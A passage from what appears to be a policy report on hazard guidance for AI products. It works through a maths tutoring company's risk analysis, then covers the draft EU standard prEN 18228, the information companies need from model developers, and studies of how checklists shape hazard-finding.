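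Next, it records how its product differs from the generic tutor in the guidance. The generic tutor marks essays and communicates only with the pupil, while this one marks only numerical answers and also emails parents. The company then goes through the listed hazards, looks for others, and writes down a decision on each:

| Hazard | Listed? | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor explains a method wrongly | Yes | Control | The model sometimes makes mistakes in algebra, and the pupil can't tell |
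| The tutor misses signs that a pupil is in danger | Yes | Control | Children confide in it even though it only teaches maths |
| The tutor gives lower marks to essays by pupils who are still learning the language | Yes | Rule out | It marks only numbers, which ordinary software compares with the right answer |
| The weekly email tells a parent what a child said about that parent | No | Add and control | The email summarises the child's conversations |

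The company's reason for ruling out unfair essay marking is good because an outsider can check it. "We think this is unlikely" would not be enough. The company also notes that the hazard will return if it ever adds essay marking, and it looks for similar hazards that might remain. For example, a girl who moved to the country last year may get a discount question wrong because she doesn't know the phrase "marked down", and the tutor may then send her back to percentages she already understands. The company keeps that hazard on its list.

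The company found the unlisted hazard by drawing a diagram of who receives information from whom, as an analyst would in STPA. Suppose a girl tells the tutor that her father hits her. On Friday, the email tells her father that she "seemed upset about things at home". Every part of the product has worked as intended. The guidance's control for a pupil in danger, alerting a parent, would have done the same harm sooner. The company therefore has to change that control too, so it sends the alerts to the member of school staff responsible for child protection.

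The company first changes the design. It rewrites the program that produces the email so that the program can read exercise scores but not conversations. To reduce wrong explanations, it gives the arithmetic to a calculator instead of the model. It then adds a protective measure, another program that checks each line of algebra and withholds any explanation that fails. Finally, it advises pupils in a note to ask their teacher if the tutor's method differs from the one they learned in class.

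Before testing, the company decides that at most one explanation in 200 may contain an error that would mislead a pupil. Maths teachers then judge 1,000 explanations. If they find at most one such error, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below its limit. If they find two or more, it can't be that confident, so it would have to improve the product and test again on new questions.

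If the teachers find one error, the company should expect about 50 misleading explanations among the 50,000 the tutor gives each week, and there could be more than 200. The company records this residual risk along with its decisions and test results. After release, it tracks how often teachers correct the tutor and how long the school takes to read an alert. It will repeat the analysis if the product changes and rerun the tests whenever the model changes.

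### The draft standard prEN 18228

If the company sells to schools in the EU, it may also need prEN 18228, the draft European standard on risk management for AI. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that evaluate what students have learned, even if the results are only used to guide their next lesson, so it probably covers this tutor but not a chatbot that only answers homework questions. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that only the law, not a standard, determines whether a product is on the list.

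CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a process that would suit the tutoring company's work fairly well. Hazard guidance would help most with *risk identification*, in which the provider describes the system and its likely uses, and looks for hazards.

Several of the draft's definitions would affect the tutor. Everyone under 18 counts as part of a vulnerable group, which includes all the tutor's users. Misuse can be intentional, as when a pupil cheats in a test, or unintentional, as when a pupil asks the tutor for diet advice. Harm includes any interference with fundamental rights, even if the person loses nothing and never finds out. The email to the father would therefore count as a harm to the girl's privacy even if he never opened it. The draft also mentions consulting representatives of those affected, such as charities. A child protection charity would probably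 have noticed the problem with the email quickly.

Annex A, the closest thing in the draft to a hazard list, gives examples of hazards with related risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. But it covers all AI systems in only five pages, so it can't go into much detail about tutors. It is also *informative*, meaning it contains no requirements. A provider can use its examples as a model for its own entries, but would still need something longer for its type of product.

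The draft requires providers to set objective *risk acceptability criteria* but does not specify acceptable levels of risk, so the company could not use it to determine whether one misleading explanation in 200 is acceptable. The draft defines acceptable risk by the current values of society, according to iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, an online shop's page with a longer sample of the text. The company could ask teachers and parents what they would accept, or measure how often textbooks and human tutors make such errors. Another provider could do the same and settle on one in 50. If public guidance included a suggested figure and the evidence for it, schools could at least compare the two products.

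The company was right to choose its limit before the test, because a team that has just measured an error rate of 0.8% may justify a limit of 1% so that its system passes. The draft also covers criteria for the overall residual risk. A tutor could meet the limit for each hazard and still expose pupils to too much risk in total.

According to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from VDE, a German technology association that sells advice on the subject, the draft ranks controls in the same order as ISO/IEC do, from safer design down to information for users. The AI Act asks providers to remove or reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, and to use other measures for the risks that remain, so VDE's claim that the Act sets no such priority seems too strong. If the overall residual risk is still unacceptable, the provider may not sell the system. Otherwise,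 the provider has to disclose the remaining risks in the instructions for use.

The standard, prEN 18228, is not finished. The committee completed its draft in December 2025, according to ETUC, and the public enquiry began on 7 May 2026. The Greek comment period ended on 30 June, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), while DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 September to 11 November for the German one. iTeh gives a publication date of 30 March 2027, about eight months before the duties for standalone high-risk systems begin.

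That date could slip if prEN 18228 fails its enquiry, as the quality management draft did. If it passes, the committee may use the shortcut that CEN-CENELEC approved in 2025, so the first edition could contain faults that people had already pointed out. The draft's reference to prEN 18229-1 for transparency and human oversight will also need to change, because the committee has since moved those topics into separate parts (Portail Qualité, *AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026).

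### Information from the model's developer

The tutoring company can't see how the developer trained the model or what it found in its tests. To analyse its own product, it needs at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, how long it will stay available, and notice before anything changes;
- how often the model makes common kinds of mistake, and how the developer measured this;
- conditions in which the model gets worse, such as very long conversations;
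- which safeguards come with the rented model and which exist only in the developer's own app;
- what happens to the children's messages;
- faults that other customers have reported.

Missing information about safeguards could be especially dangerous. If the developer's own chatbot shows a crisis line to suicidal users, the tutoring company may assume that the rented model does the same. Each company could then believe that the other was providing this safeguard.

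Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. The required minimum includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, accepted formats and the kind of data used in training, but the Act does not specifically require error rates. A maths teacher would learn far more from "wrong in 2% of algebra problems at this level" than from the number of parameters.

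The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models includes a standard documentation form. Developers that sign it also promise to answer reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days. The European Parliament reports that the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026, so for now the code is the main source of detail.

Leading developers' published safety reports help with different questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that these developers mostly express acceptable risk as *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Other safety-critical industries usually start from how likely and how severe a harm is. A threshold for help with biological weapons matters to society, but it doesn't help the tutoring company decide how many misleading algebra lessons are acceptable.

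The company can measure some of what the developer doesn't tell it. If a teacher needs two minutes to judge an explanation, the test of 1,000 explanations takes about 33 hours. The company can do this twice a year, but not every time the developer changes the model without warning. A month's notice of changes may therefore be more useful to the company than a longer technical report.

### Optional, compulsory and predefined assessments

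Hazard guidance can have more or less legal force. As an *optional reference*, like FDA's food tables or Annex A of the draft standard, it would reduce the research the tutoring company has to do. The company could ignore it without breaking the law, though a court might later ask why it did. This kind of guidance is the easiest to publish early because its mistakes would not force anyone to do the wrong thing.

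A law can instead require companies to take the guidance into account. Under the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, services where users can come across each other's content must assess the risk of illegal content and consider Ofcom's risk profiles when they do so. The profiles list features of services, such as livestreams or private messages, and the kinds of illegal harm that Ofcom associates with each. A service looks up the harms listed for its features, then uses its own evidence to rate each risk as negligible, low, medium or high. It must keep a written record of the assessment and update it if Ofcom makes a significant change to a relevant profile.

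Suppose the tutoring company added a forum where pupils could post solutions and message each other. In the profiles, the company would find the risk of grooming, which Ofcom associates with child users and private messages. It could still decide that its risk was low, for example because only pupils in the same class could message each other, but it would need evidence. The profiles give the company a free summary of the regulator's research and a good idea of what the regulator will ask, but the company can no longer leave out a hazard just because nobody thought of it.

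The regulator can also *do the risk assessment in advance*, as EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has done for some common drone operations. A company that wants to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight normally has to assess the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, then get permission from its national authority. One of EASA's predefined assessments covers drones up to three metres across that fly below about 150 metres over sparsely populated areas, in airspace without air traffic control. An operator whose flight fits that description shows that it meets the listed conditions and applies for permission. An operator that wants to fly over a town has to do its own assessment.

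A predefined assessment for maths tutors might require a tested model version, no contact with parents, and trained staff who read alerts within an hour. A company that met these conditions could skip most of the analysis, which might save it weeks of work and a consultant's fee. The company in this example could not use the assessment unless it stopped sending its weekly email to parents.

The regulator would also take on more responsibility, because a hazard it missed would affect every product that relied on the assessment. EASA can set conditions such as size and height because they stay the same from one flight to the next. A rented model can change overnight, so an AI regulator would have to approve particular versions or require new tests after every change. Predefined assessments therefore seem suitable only for narrow products with stable models. For most types of AI system, a duty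 to take the guidance into account would be a better aim, once companies have used an optional version long enough to find its mistakes.

### How AI teams have responded to safety methods

The case for guidance assumes that many AI developers lack training in safety engineering. The best evidence for this comes from interviews. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they managed social and ethical risks, introduced them to FMEA and STPA, and asked for their first reactions.

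Rismani, Shelby and colleagues concluded that existing practices were disjointed and inconsistent, and that either method could give them a suitable structure. But they expected serious difficulty fitting the methods into such a fast-moving industry. A team that releases a new version every two weeks would get little use from an STPA that takes eight months.

The interviews only partly support the assumption. They show how people work and what they think of the methods, but not how many hazards their teams missed or whether a safety engineer would have found more. People who agree to be interviewed about ethical risks may care about them more than most developers do, so ordinary practice could be worse than the interviews suggest.

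For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They found that fairness work often depended on motivated individuals and improvised processes. A checklist could help these individuals by giving them an official reason to raise a problem. But the practitioners wanted it to fit their existing work, and teams might treat it as a box-ticking exercise.

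The tutoring company's programmers already keep a list of tasks and run automatic tests before each release. They would be much more likely to use the guidance if each hazard came as an entry they could import into that list, with sample conversations to test, so a 200-page PDF would probably be the wrong format.

### Whether lists make people stop looking

The main objection to hazard lists is that a company may consider everything on the list and then stop. An experiment suggests that people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how many failures in 100 each branch would account for. People who saw the full diagram put about 8 in the branch for "all other problems". Others saw a version with three of the main branches missing. They should have moved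 those failures to "all other problems", for a total of about 47, but they put only 14 there. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

A hazard list with large gaps could therefore look almost complete, even to an expert. But the experiment only measured how complete people thought the diagram was, and did not test whether they would have found more faults without it.

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, had 48 graduate students look for faults in written software requirements. Some used their own judgement, some used a general checklist, and some used *scenarios*, which were sets of detailed questions aimed at particular kinds of fault. The checklist group did no better than the group using its own judgement. The scenario group found the most faults, and it was no worse than the others at finding faults its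 scenarios did not cover.

This is weak evidence against the objection, because a focused aid did not seem to stop people from noticing other faults. It comes from one experiment with students, and replications did not always find that scenarios were better. The students were also looking for faults already in a document, while someone looking for hazards has to imagine events that have not happened. The objection still seems partly right, because lists can make people overconfident, but no one has shown that lists make people find fewer hazards overall.

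People may also tick items without doing them. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that staff had always completed the checklist before the first cut. Staff skipped at least one item in every operation. A regulator that only checked whether the tutoring company had filled in every row might be misled in the same way.

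Several remedies are plausible, though nobody appears to have tested them on hazard guidance for AI. The company could search for hazards before reading the guidance, so that the list could not limit what it thought of. It could also assign one person to look only for unlisted hazards. Requiring every company to find, say, three unlisted hazards would be a mistake, because a company that had found one serious hazard would add two trivial ones.

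Some entries in the guidance could be questions, as in the scenarios. The question "For each message the product sends, who receives it, and could that person be a danger to the user?" would have led the company directly to the problem with its email, whereas the entry "Privacy" probably would not have.

Inspectors could help by asking a company to describe a hazard it had found for itself and demonstrate how it controls that hazard. The tutoring company could open a test account, type that a parent had hit the pupil, and show the inspector the alert to the school and the email to the parent.
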